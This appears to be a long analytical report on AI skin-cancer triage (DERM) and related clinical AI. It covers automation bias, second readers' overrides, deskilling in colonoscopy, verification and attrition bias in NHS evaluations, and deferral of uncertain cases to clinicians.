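Expert oversight worked better in a randomised cardiology trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026). General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of the model's responses. They often described these as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. They usually recognised the hallucinations, and their assessments with the model's help contained fewer errors overall. But because the cardiologists reported the hallucinations themselves, the 6.5% excludes any they missed.

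*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised trials of language models have used written cases. It tested spoken suggestions given while the doctor was still questioning a simulated patient, and it describes a sign of over-reliance. Suggestions this early could influence which questions the doctor asks, as well as how she interprets the answers.

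### Does the AI do better alone?

GPT-4 working alone scored 92% on the cases in Goh's trial, well above the physicians who had access to it. Such results have encouraged some people to claim that clinicians only make the AI's answers worse.

Evidence from dermatology is similar. In another experiment by Yan and colleagues, 37 readers, ranging from a nurse to dermatologists, diagnosed photographs covering 128 skin conditions. Their average score on a four-point scale rose from 2.83 to 3.08 with PanDerm's help, but PanDerm alone scored 3.6. The researchers attribute the gap to clinicians using its advice selectively, which they approve of because it preserves diagnostic autonomy. This view is generous, since the readers must have rejected a lot of good advice.

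In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, too, the network's accuracy of 47% was well above the 36% that dermatologists achieved with its help. The comparison was unfair, though, because the network chose among nine categories, while the dermatologists typed their diagnoses without knowing which diseases would appear.

Tschandl and colleagues' figures for individual readers don't clearly support their claim that good AI support beats both physicians and AI working alone. The commentary *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026) cites this claim as a success for partnership. Readers who saw the network's probabilities were right 77.0% of the time, while the network's own accuracy on the benchmark test images was 80.3%, or 77.7% if each diagnosis counts equally. The clear improvement came from combining the network's probabilities with the ratings of many people, which a dermatologist working alone can't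 do.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in many fields, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared human–AI combinations with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse. It tended to do better when the human alone was more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. This fits the formula for overrides, because when an AI is very accurate, a clinician has few mistakes to correct and many right answers to wrongly override.

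These studies don't show that dermatologists should stop checking moles, because they test only part of the job. A written case usually contains the facts somebody thought relevant, so it doesn't test whether a doctor would have noticed or asked about them. Image studies leave out even more. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020) found that an algorithm alone was more accurate than dermatologists using it, but the dermatologists weren't told the patient's age or history or where the lesion was. They also had to choose between "melanoma" and "mole", whereas in a clinic they would probably remove a lesion if they were unsure.

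The woman's dermatologist has the patient's history. Experiments that withhold such information can't show whether software would outperform a dermatologist who has it, but they suggest that the dermatologist shouldn't expect to outperform good software by looking at the same picture.

Sánchez suggests that clinicians benefit most from AI advice they can check easily. During a colonoscopy, the software draws a box around a possible polyp and the doctor looks at that spot. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, the software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor checking a language model's diagnosis, however, has to redo most of the reasoning.

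Sánchez's explanation is untested, but if it is right, "benign" is one of the harder outputs to check. The label doesn't point to any part of the picture, so the dermatologist has to examine the whole lesion, as they would without DERM.

### Cancers that readers overruled

Wrongful rejection is easiest to see in breast screening, where years of follow-up can show whether the AI was right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second human reader with Google's AI, using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS centres. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, a pair of readers made the final decision, a step called *arbitration*. At one centre, arbitration also covered every case that the AI and the first reader both marked for recall.

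The arbitrating readers overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer. Doctors had found 13 of these cancers at the original screening, 28 before the next screening round and 52 at the next round. The AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of the cancers later found between rounds, but only 9% were still flagged after arbitration.

The same process raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which would have spared nearly 3,900 women without cancer an unnecessary recall. The final results were about as good as those of two human readers. It would therefore be unfair to judge the readers only by the 93 cancers, but they mostly rejected AI advice that could have led to earlier diagnosis.

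Some of those rejections were reasonable. Researchers knew the tumour's position in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. It had correctly flagged cancer in these women, but a reader who inspected the marked spot would have found nothing there. In another 24 women, it had marked only the cancer.

Additional evidence may have misled the readers too. They had earlier mammograms for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with 51% of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI. In about two-thirds of the overruled cancers with earlier mammograms, they said those images had changed their decision. A cancer that looks much as it did three years ago can seem harmless. A dermatologist could make the same mistake when a patient says her mole has always looked like that.

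The study was retrospective, so the readers knew that their decisions wouldn't affect the women. Several of the researchers also worked for Google.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most popular way to help clinicians spot wrong AI advice is to explain the AI's answer, often with a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Another is to show similar images with a known diagnosis. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) compared these approaches in an experiment with 69 physicians. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, and the AI's diagnosis was correct for about two-thirds of them.

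| What the physician saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **X-ray only** | 45% | 24% |
| **AI diagnosis** | 64% | 27% |
| **AI diagnosis and saliency map** | 65% | 25% |
| **AI diagnosis and comparison images** | 69% | 27% |

The comparison images did slightly better when the AI was right, but the margins of error were about 12 percentage points either way. None of the formats clearly helped when the AI was wrong.

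Physicians did just as badly on the X-rays in the last column without an AI diagnosis as with one, so those X-rays were probably hard. Solomon and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that physicians trusted the AI too much, but the table doesn't support this.

In the study by Tschandl and colleagues, comparison images didn't improve accuracy. Readers spent an average of 16.5 seconds on them, compared with 4.6 seconds on the probabilities, and tended to ignore them over time. A different way of choosing or displaying the images might work better.

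Explanations have a similar record. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model, but they didn't significantly reduce the damage it did.

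One reason may be that a saliency map shows which area of the image the software used, but not whether it interpreted that area correctly. Sánchez adds that such explanations are approximations produced after the prediction, and that a persuasive one can increase trust in a wrong answer. Written arguments from a language model might work differently. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly tested whether the model's diagnosis was correct and neglected how its explanation affected the physician's decision.

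Wrong AI advice can still mislead clinicians who record their own view first. Participants in Tschandl's experiment gave a diagnosis before seeing the network's answer, but the sabotaged network misled them anyway. The experiment can't show whether recording a view first reduced the harm, because nobody saw the network's answer before giving a diagnosis. Asking clinicians to record their view would still be worthwhile, because it takes little effort and would let the hospital see which decisions the advice had changed.

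Showing the software's uncertainty might make clinicians more willing to disagree with it, since readers in Tschandl's study changed their minds less often when the network's output only weakly favored a diagnosis. This would help only if the software's confidence were lower when it was wrong. DERM's labels don't show uncertainty.

The evidence on training is mixed. Physicians who had taken the 20-hour AI course were still misled, but the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it. Training in how to read images looks more promising. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their network gave unusual weight to the skin around actinic keratoses, which are lesions caused by sun damage. They taught medical students to look for sun damage in that surrounding skin, and the students' accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

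The order of the buttons affects how often doctors accept AI advice. Groh and colleagues found that doctors chose "Update my top prediction" less often when it was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, which lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and 7 points for primary-care doctors. The suggestions were right more often than the doctors were, so a layout that encouraged acceptance helped. The same layout would probably do harm with less accurate software. A hospital should therefore check whether its screen makes agreeing quicker than overriding, since even a small difference in effort could change doctors' decisions.

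### Rare mistakes and busy readers

In the mammography experiment, nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. A dermatologist who checks DERM's "benign" labels would see about one missed cancer in every 260 lesions, or one every six or seven sessions at forty cases a session. If she agrees with the label, she may never learn that it was wrong.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people monitor automated systems less carefully when errors are rare, and that time pressure and heavy workloads make them rely more on automation. Hospitals often introduce AI to save time, but some of that saving may come from clinicians checking less carefully. AHRQ doesn't say how large these effects are in a clinic. Experiments in which the AI makes many mistakes may underestimate them, because participants who keep noticing errors have a reason to stay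 alert.

Difficulty matters as well as workload. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. AI can also shift readers' work from routine cases to disputed ones. In the study by Warren and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI would have halved initial mammogram readings but increased arbitrations by 53%.

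Reduced vigilance could make a second read much less useful. Suppose a dermatologist would catch 71% of the cancers DERM misses when working without its answer, but only 39% after seeing "benign", the same percentages as in the eye-tracking study. The hospital would then need about 670 second reads to catch one cancer, instead of 370. Those percentages come from ten people reading mammograms, so they only illustrate how much the reader's attention matters.

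Hiding the label wouldn't solve this if the dermatologist reviews only lesions that DERM has cleared, because she would know what the label was. The hospital could mix in some flagged lesions and ask for her decision before revealing any labels. It could also add images of known cancers, as long as they couldn't affect a real patient's care. Both would take up reading time, but they would make cancers less rare in her queue and show the hospital whether she was still finding them. (How second readers have performed in NHS skin clinics is a separate question.)

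### Loss of skill

Clinicians may also get worse at working without AI once they are used to having it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after.

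That is a large fall, but Sánchez rightly treats it as an early signal. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else at the centres may have changed. The study also doesn't show whether any loss of skill would last.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that didn't find the same effect. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

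| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, with adjustment for patient differences where needed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than before (95% confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher). In the Polish study, the estimated odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI. A loss that large therefore looks unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors.

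However, the two studies did not measure quite the same thing. In the 685-patient trial, the software mainly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than 10 mm, many of them 5 mm or less. If doctors mainly lose the ability to spot the smallest growths, a count of polyps of at least 5 mm could miss much of the loss. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the AI completely in the last phase, while the Polish centres used it routinely. Switching back and forth might lead doctors to pay less attention on the days without it.

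The order of the Norwegian phases was also not random. Inexperienced doctors would normally improve over two years of practice, which could hide some loss of skill, and three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better without it, but they studied only six doctors.

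Colonoscopy is an imperfect guide to dermatology because a doctor performing a colonoscopy has to notice a polyp on a moving image, while a dermatologist reviewing DERM's results judges a lesion that somebody has already photographed. Dermatologists could lose practice in a different way if DERM discharged patients autonomously, because they would see fewer ordinary harmless moles, some of which help them learn how much normal moles vary. To check for a loss of skill, a hospital could test its dermatologists on images with known diagnoses before it changes the pathway and on a comparable set a year later, both times without DERM's labels.

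## What AI triage missed, and what second readers caught, in NHS skin clinics

Most experiments on automation bias used planted errors, so a reader's mistake harmed no patient. NHS hospitals have recorded what happened when consultants checked DERM's real results. Those records show roughly how many cancers DERM misses, how many of those a second reader catches, and how many patients the second reader brings in needlessly. Staff at Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, helped write most of the studies of these results, so it matters who wrote each one.

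### Two trials against dermatologists

*Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* is the main paper on the DERM-003 trial, which compared DERM with dermatologists who saw the patients in person. Its lead author, Helen Marsden, works for Skin Analytics. DERM caught 96.0% of the cancers and the dermatologists caught 93.8%. With about 260 cancers among the 585 lesions, that is a difference of about six cancers, which could easily be due to chance. The gap in specificity was much wider, with DERM clearing 45.0% of the lesions without cancer and the dermatologists clearing 77.4%.

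*Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) gives margins of error for a closely related measure, the share of benign lesions recognised as benign. DERM recognised 43.9% (95% confidence interval 37.4% to 50.6%) and the dermatologists 73.9% (67.6% to 79.4%), a gap too large to be explained by chance. However, a dermatologist had assessed every lesion before it entered the trial, and 44% of the lesions were cancers, so the benign ones were probably harder to recognise than those that GPs usually refer.

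DERM-005 was closer to ordinary triage. Consultants at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital remotely reviewed photographs of newly referred lesions. DERM analysed separate iPhone pictures of the same lesions later, so the consultants never saw its results. Of the 789 lesions analysed, 67 were cancers. Marsden led this trial too, with several colleagues from the company.

| | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
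|---|---|---|
| **DERM, trial thresholds** | 91.0% (80.9–96.3) | 83.2% (80.3–85.9) |
| **DERM, NHS thresholds** | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 73.3% (69.9–76.4) |
| **Remote dermatologists** | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 71.9% (68.4–75.1) |

The figures of 94.0% and 97.0% differ by only two cancers, 63 versus 65 out of 67. At the NHS thresholds, DERM caught all eight melanomas, and the four cancers it missed were basal cell carcinomas. At the trial thresholds, it labelled one melanoma "benign".

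The main finding of *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* is that DERM cleared significantly more harmless lesions than the dermatologists did. But that result depends on the trial thresholds, which the researchers chose based on earlier studies' estimate that dermatologists catch about 91% of skin cancers. The dermatologists in this trial caught a higher share. At the thresholds NHS hospitals were using, DERM's lead in clearing harmless lesions shrank to 1.4 percentage points. The researchers' estimate that DERM could save about £156,000 per 1,000 patients also assumes the trial thresholds.

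The researchers calculated the results for the NHS thresholds only after the trial, and Walton and colleagues rate that analysis at high risk of bias. It is still the more relevant analysis for a hospital that uses those thresholds.

### What the second readers overturned

Neither trial tested a second read. The best published counts come from the study by Thomas and colleagues in Birmingham and West Suffolk, where consultants working with Skin Analytics did the second reads. Several of the study's authors worked for the company.

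| | Discharges reviewed | Overturned | Cancers found | Overrides per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Birmingham, older version** | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 11 | 46 |
| **West Suffolk, older version** | 168 | 81 (48%) | 1 | 81 |
| **Birmingham, newer version** | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 0 | none found |
| **West Suffolk, newer version** | 297 | 146 (49%) | 0 | none found |

In Birmingham, 11 of the 502 overrides of the older version found a cancer and 491 did not. These overrides did more good than harm only if a missed cancer is at least 45 times as bad as a needless review (491 ÷ 11). They were therefore worthwhile on average at a 1% action threshold, which implies that a missed cancer is 99 times as bad, but not at 3%, which implies about 32 times. In West Suffolk, 1 of 81 overrides found a cancer, so the ratio would have to be at least 80, but a single cancer is very little evidence.

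The average also hides differences between overrides. A reader who rejects more than a third of DERM's discharges must be acting on fairly weak suspicions in some cases. If the Birmingham readers had accepted DERM's discharge of the 200 cases that worried them least, and still caught all 11 cancers, the required ratio would have fallen from 45 to 26.

Some of these reviews were more useful than the word "needless" suggests. Of the 1,430 Birmingham lesions that the newer version labelled "benign" and that had a final diagnosis, 97 were pre-cancerous or atypical. An override that finds Bowen's disease does the patient some good, although it counts as a failure in the calculation above. Hospital dermatologists also kept most of the patients whose AI result was overturned on the pathway. They discharged 39% of them in Birmingham with each version, and 11% and 26% in West Suffolk with the two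 versions.

But this also means that most overrides led to more than another look at the photographs. The patients the hospital dermatologists kept on had further appointments or biopsies, and few of them had cancer. A fair estimate of the harm would have to include those appointments and biopsies.

The reading also takes consultants' time. In Birmingham, they read 127 of the older version's discharges for each cancer they found. At the £17 per read that NICE quotes, that is about £2,200 per cancer, not counting the cost of any further appointments.

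Second readers at the two hospitals overrode the newer version 734 times and found no cancers. The true rate of cancers among such overrides could still be above zero. If one override in 245 led to a cancer diagnosis, a run of 734 without one would happen about 5% of the time. Even at that rate, a missed cancer would have to be more than 240 times as bad as a needless review to justify the overrides. Thomas and colleagues conclude that hospitals can safely stop the second read for low-risk lesions, and if the true rate is zero, they have a strong case.

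In another analysis from Birmingham, DERM missed one of 190 cancers, which the dermatologist caught. Medscape's *AI Can Flag Skin Cancer With Near-Perfect Accuracy* describes these results, which covered about 6,900 patients and were presented at a 2023 conference. A 2021 version of the AI had caught only 84% of cancers. The conference results are hardly independent confirmation, because Walton and colleagues treat them as part of the same Birmingham evaluation.

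### Cancers that nobody looked for

Across the two versions, the second readers agreed with DERM about 2,027 patients, who left the pathway without a biopsy. This creates *verification bias*, the distortion that arises when only some results get a definitive test. The untested results matter most here, because if DERM and the reader both mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole, the study would count it as a correct discharge or leave it out.

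Thomas and colleagues looked for patients who came back with the same lesion and turned out to have cancer, and found none among those discharged after a DERM assessment. That is mildly reassuring, but some patients had left the pathway only weeks before the study ended, and a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma can take far longer than that to cause concern. A patient might also have gone to a different hospital.

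The Birmingham readers found 11 cancers that the older version of DERM had marked for discharge. If they caught only half of such cancers, another 11 patients would have gone home with cancer. DERM's sensitivity would fall only slightly, from 96.0% to 94.6%, because it flagged more than 700 other cancers. But the share of its discharges that were cancers would double, from 0.8% to 1.6%. A hospital considering autonomous use needs to know that share, and verification bias distorts it more than it distorts sensitivity.

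The bias can also make software look worse than it is. In DERM-005, the dermatologists discharged 35 lesions that DERM would have labelled as cancer at the NHS thresholds. Nobody followed up these lesions, because DERM analysed the pictures too long after the appointments. All 35 count as false alarms for DERM in the trial. If three were cancers, DERM's sensitivity would be 94.3% and the dermatologists' 92.9%, which would reverse their order.

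A related problem is that the doctors who made the final diagnosis in Birmingham and West Suffolk could see DERM's answer. Thomas and colleagues think this is unlikely to have biased the results, partly because doctors are generally sceptical of AI. The experiments on automation bias are a good reason to doubt their conclusion. Kashini Andrew, who led the Birmingham conference study, told Medscape that seeing the AI's diagnosis may have influenced the dermatologist.

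No study can fix this by biopsying every lesion, because cutting out hundreds of harmless moles would be unethical. Studies of dermatologists working without AI have the same weakness.

### The dispute over missing results

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), from hospitals and universities in England and Australia, made three main objections to the Birmingham and West Suffolk study in a *Commentary*. The study's researchers answered them the same year.

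Anderson and colleagues' most serious objection concerns patients whose results hadn't arrived. In Birmingham, the share of all referred patients with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9% while the hospital used the older version to 8.0% with the newer one. In West Suffolk it fell from 15.5% to 9.7%. Changing the software can't change how many referred patients have cancer, so Anderson and colleagues suspect that many patients in the later period were still waiting for a biopsy or laboratory report when the data were analysed. This is *attrition bias*, and it would make the newer version look better than it was.

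In their reply, *Response*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) partly concede the point. They agree that older cases were more likely to have a final result and that more missed cancers might emerge with fuller follow-up. They deny counting waiting patients as benign and say they listed them as not discharged. They also point out that the older version did well in the earlier period, when follow-up was more complete. That is true, but the older version's discharges included 12 known cancers. The case for dropping the second read rests on the newer version having no known cancers among its discharges, and that result comes from the period with the missing results.

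Missing results probably don't explain the whole improvement. At the older version's rate, 734 overrides should have led to about 15 cancer diagnoses. Even if half of those were still waiting for a result, seven or eight should have shown up, and finding none would be very unlikely. But this assumes that the missing results were spread evenly, and patients whom both DERM and a hospital dermatologist rated low-risk may have waited longest for a biopsy.

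Anderson and colleagues also object that DERM assessed only 75% of the patients, which could bias the results if the difficult cases were left out. The reply lists the reasons, most of which are exclusions in DERM's instructions, and argues that testing a device within its intended use isn't selection bias. That is fair if readers apply the results only to eligible lesions. But about 650 of the 3,575 unassessed lesions had no exclusion, and were missed because staff couldn't capture a dermoscopic picture or because of network or image quality problems.

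The last objection is about atypical moles, which are hard to tell from melanoma. Thomas and colleagues excluded them when they calculated that the newer version recognised 73.4% of benign lesions in Birmingham. According to Anderson and colleagues, that version classified only 78 of 193 atypical moles (40%) as non-malignant. The reply is that even pathologists find these moles hard to classify, and that patients with this label stay on the urgent pathway anyway. The objection doesn't affect the 64.8% specificity for cancer in Birmingham, which already includes atypical moles.

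### A larger set of company data

Walton and colleagues at the University of York had data on more patients over a longer period. The publicly funded National Institute for Health and Care Research paid for their review, but Skin Analytics supplied the data. The data covered every lesion that DERM assessed in Birmingham and at Chelsea and Westminster from April 2022 to September 2023. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, there were around 20,000 lesions.

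The sensitivity of 96.1% (95% interval 95.4% to 96.8%) and specificity of 65.4% (64.7% to 66.1%) used in the table of 1,000 lesions come from these data. The York researchers assume that all these patients had the newer version. In the earlier study, that version labelled 246 of 248 cancers (99.2%) as cancer. The drop to 96.1% is hard to explain by chance, and adding a London hospital doesn't explain it either, because sensitivity was similar at the two hospitals. Missing results in the earlier study are a likely reason, as Anderson and colleagues suspected.

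The York team also estimated what would happen without a second read. About 52% of lesions would leave the pathway or get local treatment, and 0.8% of all lesions (interval 0.7% to 0.9%) would be malignant and wrongly discharged. Most of these would be basal cell carcinomas, but 0.2% of all lesions, or roughly 40 in every 20,000, would be melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas, which can kill.

About 1 in 65 of the lesions sent home were discharged in error (0.8 ÷ 52.3). This probably overstates the error rate at most hospitals, because the analysis assumes that a hospital discharges lesions labelled as actinic keratosis or atypical moles, which normally go to a dermatologist. It also groups Bowen's disease, a pre-cancer, with basal cell carcinoma.

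Even so, 1 in 65 is four times the 0.38% risk from that table, mostly because the table assumes a prevalence of only 6%. The *Response* by Thomas and colleagues explains that national figures of this kind cover melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and rare cancers, while records of basal cell carcinoma are patchy. In their own study, 5.7% of patients had one of the cancers in the national figures, and the total rose to 12.6% when basal cell carcinomas were included.

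At a prevalence of 12.6%, the risk that a cleared lesion is some kind of skin cancer rises from 0.38% to about 0.85%, or 1 in 117. This changes little for the woman with the darkening mole, because the extra cancers are basal cell carcinomas, not melanomas. It matters more for a pearly bump on the nose, a typical site for basal cell carcinoma.

None of this shows how many of the errors a second reader would catch. An evaluation in Leicestershire measured this by following lesions from DERM's label through the second read to the hospital dermatologist's diagnosis. Walton and colleagues reproduce the table of results, but the published version withholds every count as confidential. They conclude that the accuracy of the whole pathway, including the doctors, is largely unknown.

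### Four cancers in Salford

In a newer study, Earnshaw and colleagues, who use DERM but don't work for the company, examined its first three months in their Salford department, from November 2024. Dermatologists remotely reviewed 311 lesions for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis. They discharged 231 and sent 80 to a face-to-face appointment. Of those 80, 35 had a biopsy, and four that DERM had labelled "benign" proved to be cancers, one a squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas.

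If all 80 were overrides of a benign label, one in 20 found a cancer, and they were justified if a missed cancer is at least 19 times as bad as a needless review. Second reads in Salford would then have found cancer at more than twice the rate of those in Birmingham with the older version, and would have been worthwhile even at a 3% threshold. But with only four cancers, the true yield could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 8 to 1 in 70, which includes the older version's 1 in 46.

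It isn't certain that all 311 labels were "benign", because Earnshaw and colleagues describe the 311 only as cases where the AI suggested a diagnosis. The hospital's process suggests that they were. It sends every discharge that DERM proposes to a human reviewer, and the patients who skipped the review and went straight to a dermatologist in person included some whose lesions DERM had labelled as actinic keratoses. If some of the 311 had other labels, not all of the 80 were overrides, and the rate of 1 in 20 would change. The count of four cancers would not change, because the paper reports that DERM had labelled them benign.

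The study doesn't show why Salford's readers found cancers when those in Birmingham and West Suffolk found none with the newer version. Salford may have had more complete laboratory results. Its readers also sent on a smaller share of the cases they reviewed, 26% compared with 41% at the other two hospitals with the newer version. Being more selective would explain finding more cancers per override, but not why the other hospitals' readers found none.

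The AI labelled three more cancers in Salford, including an invasive melanoma, as "actinic keratosis". These patients saw a dermatologist because Salford sends everyone with that label to a face-to-face clinic. At a hospital that treats the label as low-priority, the patient with melanoma might have waited months.

### Why Salford's specificity looks so low

Earnshaw and colleagues report a specificity of 21% and a negative predictive value of 85%. These are far below the York review's specificity of 65.4% and the negative predictive values of 99% or more in other studies, but they describe only the 353 lesions that had both a DERM label and a biopsy.

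Dermatologists biopsy lesions that worry them. They don't biopsy an obviously harmless mole that DERM clears, so the calculation leaves out DERM's correct result. The harmless lesions it does include looked suspicious enough to biopsy, so DERM flags most of them too. Judging from the published percentages, about 42% of the biopsied lesions were cancers, a much higher share than in the clinic as a whole.

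The negative predictive value depends heavily on whether unbiopsied lesions are counted. Among the biopsied lesions, about 50 had a label other than cancer, and seven of those were cancers. If the 276 reviewed lesions that nobody biopsied all had benign labels and were harmless, the seven cancers are among some 326 lesions, and the negative predictive value rises from about 85% to about 98%. The higher figure is probably too high because of verification bias, but 85% is far too low as a guide to the average patient whom DERM would discharge. Three of the seven cancers were labelled as actinic keratoses, and DERM did send those to a dermatologist.

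This selection also affects sensitivity, though less. Salford's 95.3% (interval 90.5% to 98.1%) leaves out any cancer that both DERM and the dermatologists missed, as does the dermatologists' own 88.5%. The dermatologists' figure is also unfairly low because it counts only the first diagnosis on the biopsy request, even though they were suspicious enough to order a biopsy in every case.

A trial of a product called DERM+ had almost the same design and an equally low specificity, 24.4%. In April, HealthDay (2026) reported results from 992 usable images of lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy, of which 513 were malignant. Sensitivity was 100% for squamous cell carcinoma, 99.2% for basal cell carcinoma and 93.7% for melanoma. Marsden presented the results for Skin Analytics.

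The melanoma figure deserves attention because this trial had 126 melanomas with a laboratory diagnosis, compared with eight in DERM-005. DERM+ had a sensitivity of 93.7%, missing eight of the 126. The margin of error runs from about 88% to 97%, so the result is compatible with the company's 95% target for melanoma in DERM, but it is well short of the 100% that the newer version achieved on 76 melanomas in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Some of the missed melanomas may still have had a label that leads to a dermatologist. The 126 also exclude any melanomas that the doctors didn't suspect and so didn't biopsy, and the software could do worse on those.

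### Patients discharged without a second read

This month, Lucy Thomas, lead author on the Birmingham and West Suffolk study, presented the first results from a large autonomous pathway at a conference in Vienna. The data cover 8,391 patients at two hospital sites. HealthDay (2026) doesn't name the software, but its summary describes the same risk hierarchy as DERM's, so the software is almost certainly DERM. La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, paid for part of the study.

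The AI marked 37% of patients for discharge at one site and 32% at the other. After exclusions, 31% and 25% were discharged without a clinician's review. Remote dermatologists discharged about another quarter of patients at each site. The researchers estimate that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with seeing everyone in person. The biopsy rate was 26% to 29%, compared with 43% for conventional face-to-face care, though the groups may have differed in other ways.

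HealthDay reports only that false negatives (missed cancers) were "rare" and that the researchers found no adverse outcomes in the available follow-up. The discharge rates imply that 2,100 to 2,600 people were sent home based on the AI's assessment alone. If 0.38% of them had skin cancer, that would be 8 to 10 people. At the York team's rate of 1 in 65, it would be 32 to 40. Someone could call either number rare, so the claim is of little use to a hospital without a count and the length of follow-up.

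Autonomous use also makes missed cancers harder to count. In Birmingham, West Suffolk and Salford, 16 cancers in patients DERM would have sent home were found because a dermatologist disagreed with its label and the lesion was biopsied. In the new pathway, nobody reviews the label, so a missed cancer is recorded only if the patient comes back.

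## Sending only selected cases to a clinician

A hospital can let the software decide some cases and send the rest to a dermatologist, a rule called *deferral*. DERM's autonomous pathways already do this in a simple way, since cases not labelled benign normally go to a clinician. But they treat all benign labels alike, however close the mole came to a threshold.

Suppose a dermatologist read only the 20% of the 617 cleared lesions that came closest to a threshold. If half of the missed cancers were in that group, she would find one in about every 105 reads, instead of one in about 260. This improvement depends on whether the missed cancers lie near the threshold.

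### Keeping the cases the software is sure about

In *selective prediction*, the software answers only when its uncertainty is below a chosen limit. A common measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the score for diagnosis k. Scores of 98% for benign and 2% for melanoma give an entropy of 0.14, and an even split gives 1.

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the software decides. As the limit gets stricter, coverage falls, and so should the error rate among the cases the software still decides. A *risk–coverage curve* plots that error rate against coverage. The table gives five points on the curve for an invented set of 1,000 lesions, starting with no deferral.

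| Lesions the software decides | Errors among them | Error rate | Errors sent to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| **800** | 40 | 5% | 60 |
| **600** | 20 | 3.3% | 80 |
| **400** | 8 | 2% | 92 |
| **200** | 2 | 1% | 98 |

Deferring the least certain 200 lesions halves the software's error rate on the rest, whereas deferring lesions at random would leave it at about 10% in every row. Patients benefit only if the clinician does better on those 200 than the software, which got 60 wrong. A clinician who also got 60 wrong would leave the total at 100 errors.

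Real skin images can give a similar curve. When Koole and colleagues deferred the most uncertain 20% of their test images, their best method's error rate fell from 7.4% on all the images to 2.5% on the rest. The deferred images therefore contained nearly three-quarters of the errors. An ordinary network with no special uncertainty method ranked its errors almost as well, so a hospital may not need an elaborate method.

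These figures count false alarms as well as missed cancers, so 2.5% is not the share of patients who would go home with cancer. The study used only familiar kinds of image, so it doesn't show that the model's uncertainty would reveal its errors in a new clinic. It also doesn't show that a dermatologist would correct those errors, because no clinician reviewed the deferred images.

### Confident errors stay with the software

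A rule that defers only uncertain cases never sends a confident error to a clinician. Koole and colleagues found that their methods were overconfident about the lesions that nearly all of the methods got wrong, and they conclude that changing the uncertainty cutoff wouldn't solve the problem. A strict enough cutoff would catch those lesions, but only after deferring a great many harmless ones.

Mammography has the same difficulty. *Interval cancers* are cancers found between screening rounds, after a screening that didn't detect them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one product on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers, about the same as before. The update helped with cancers that radiologists were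 already finding. Some interval cancers were probably invisible at the earlier screening, so no model could have detected them all.

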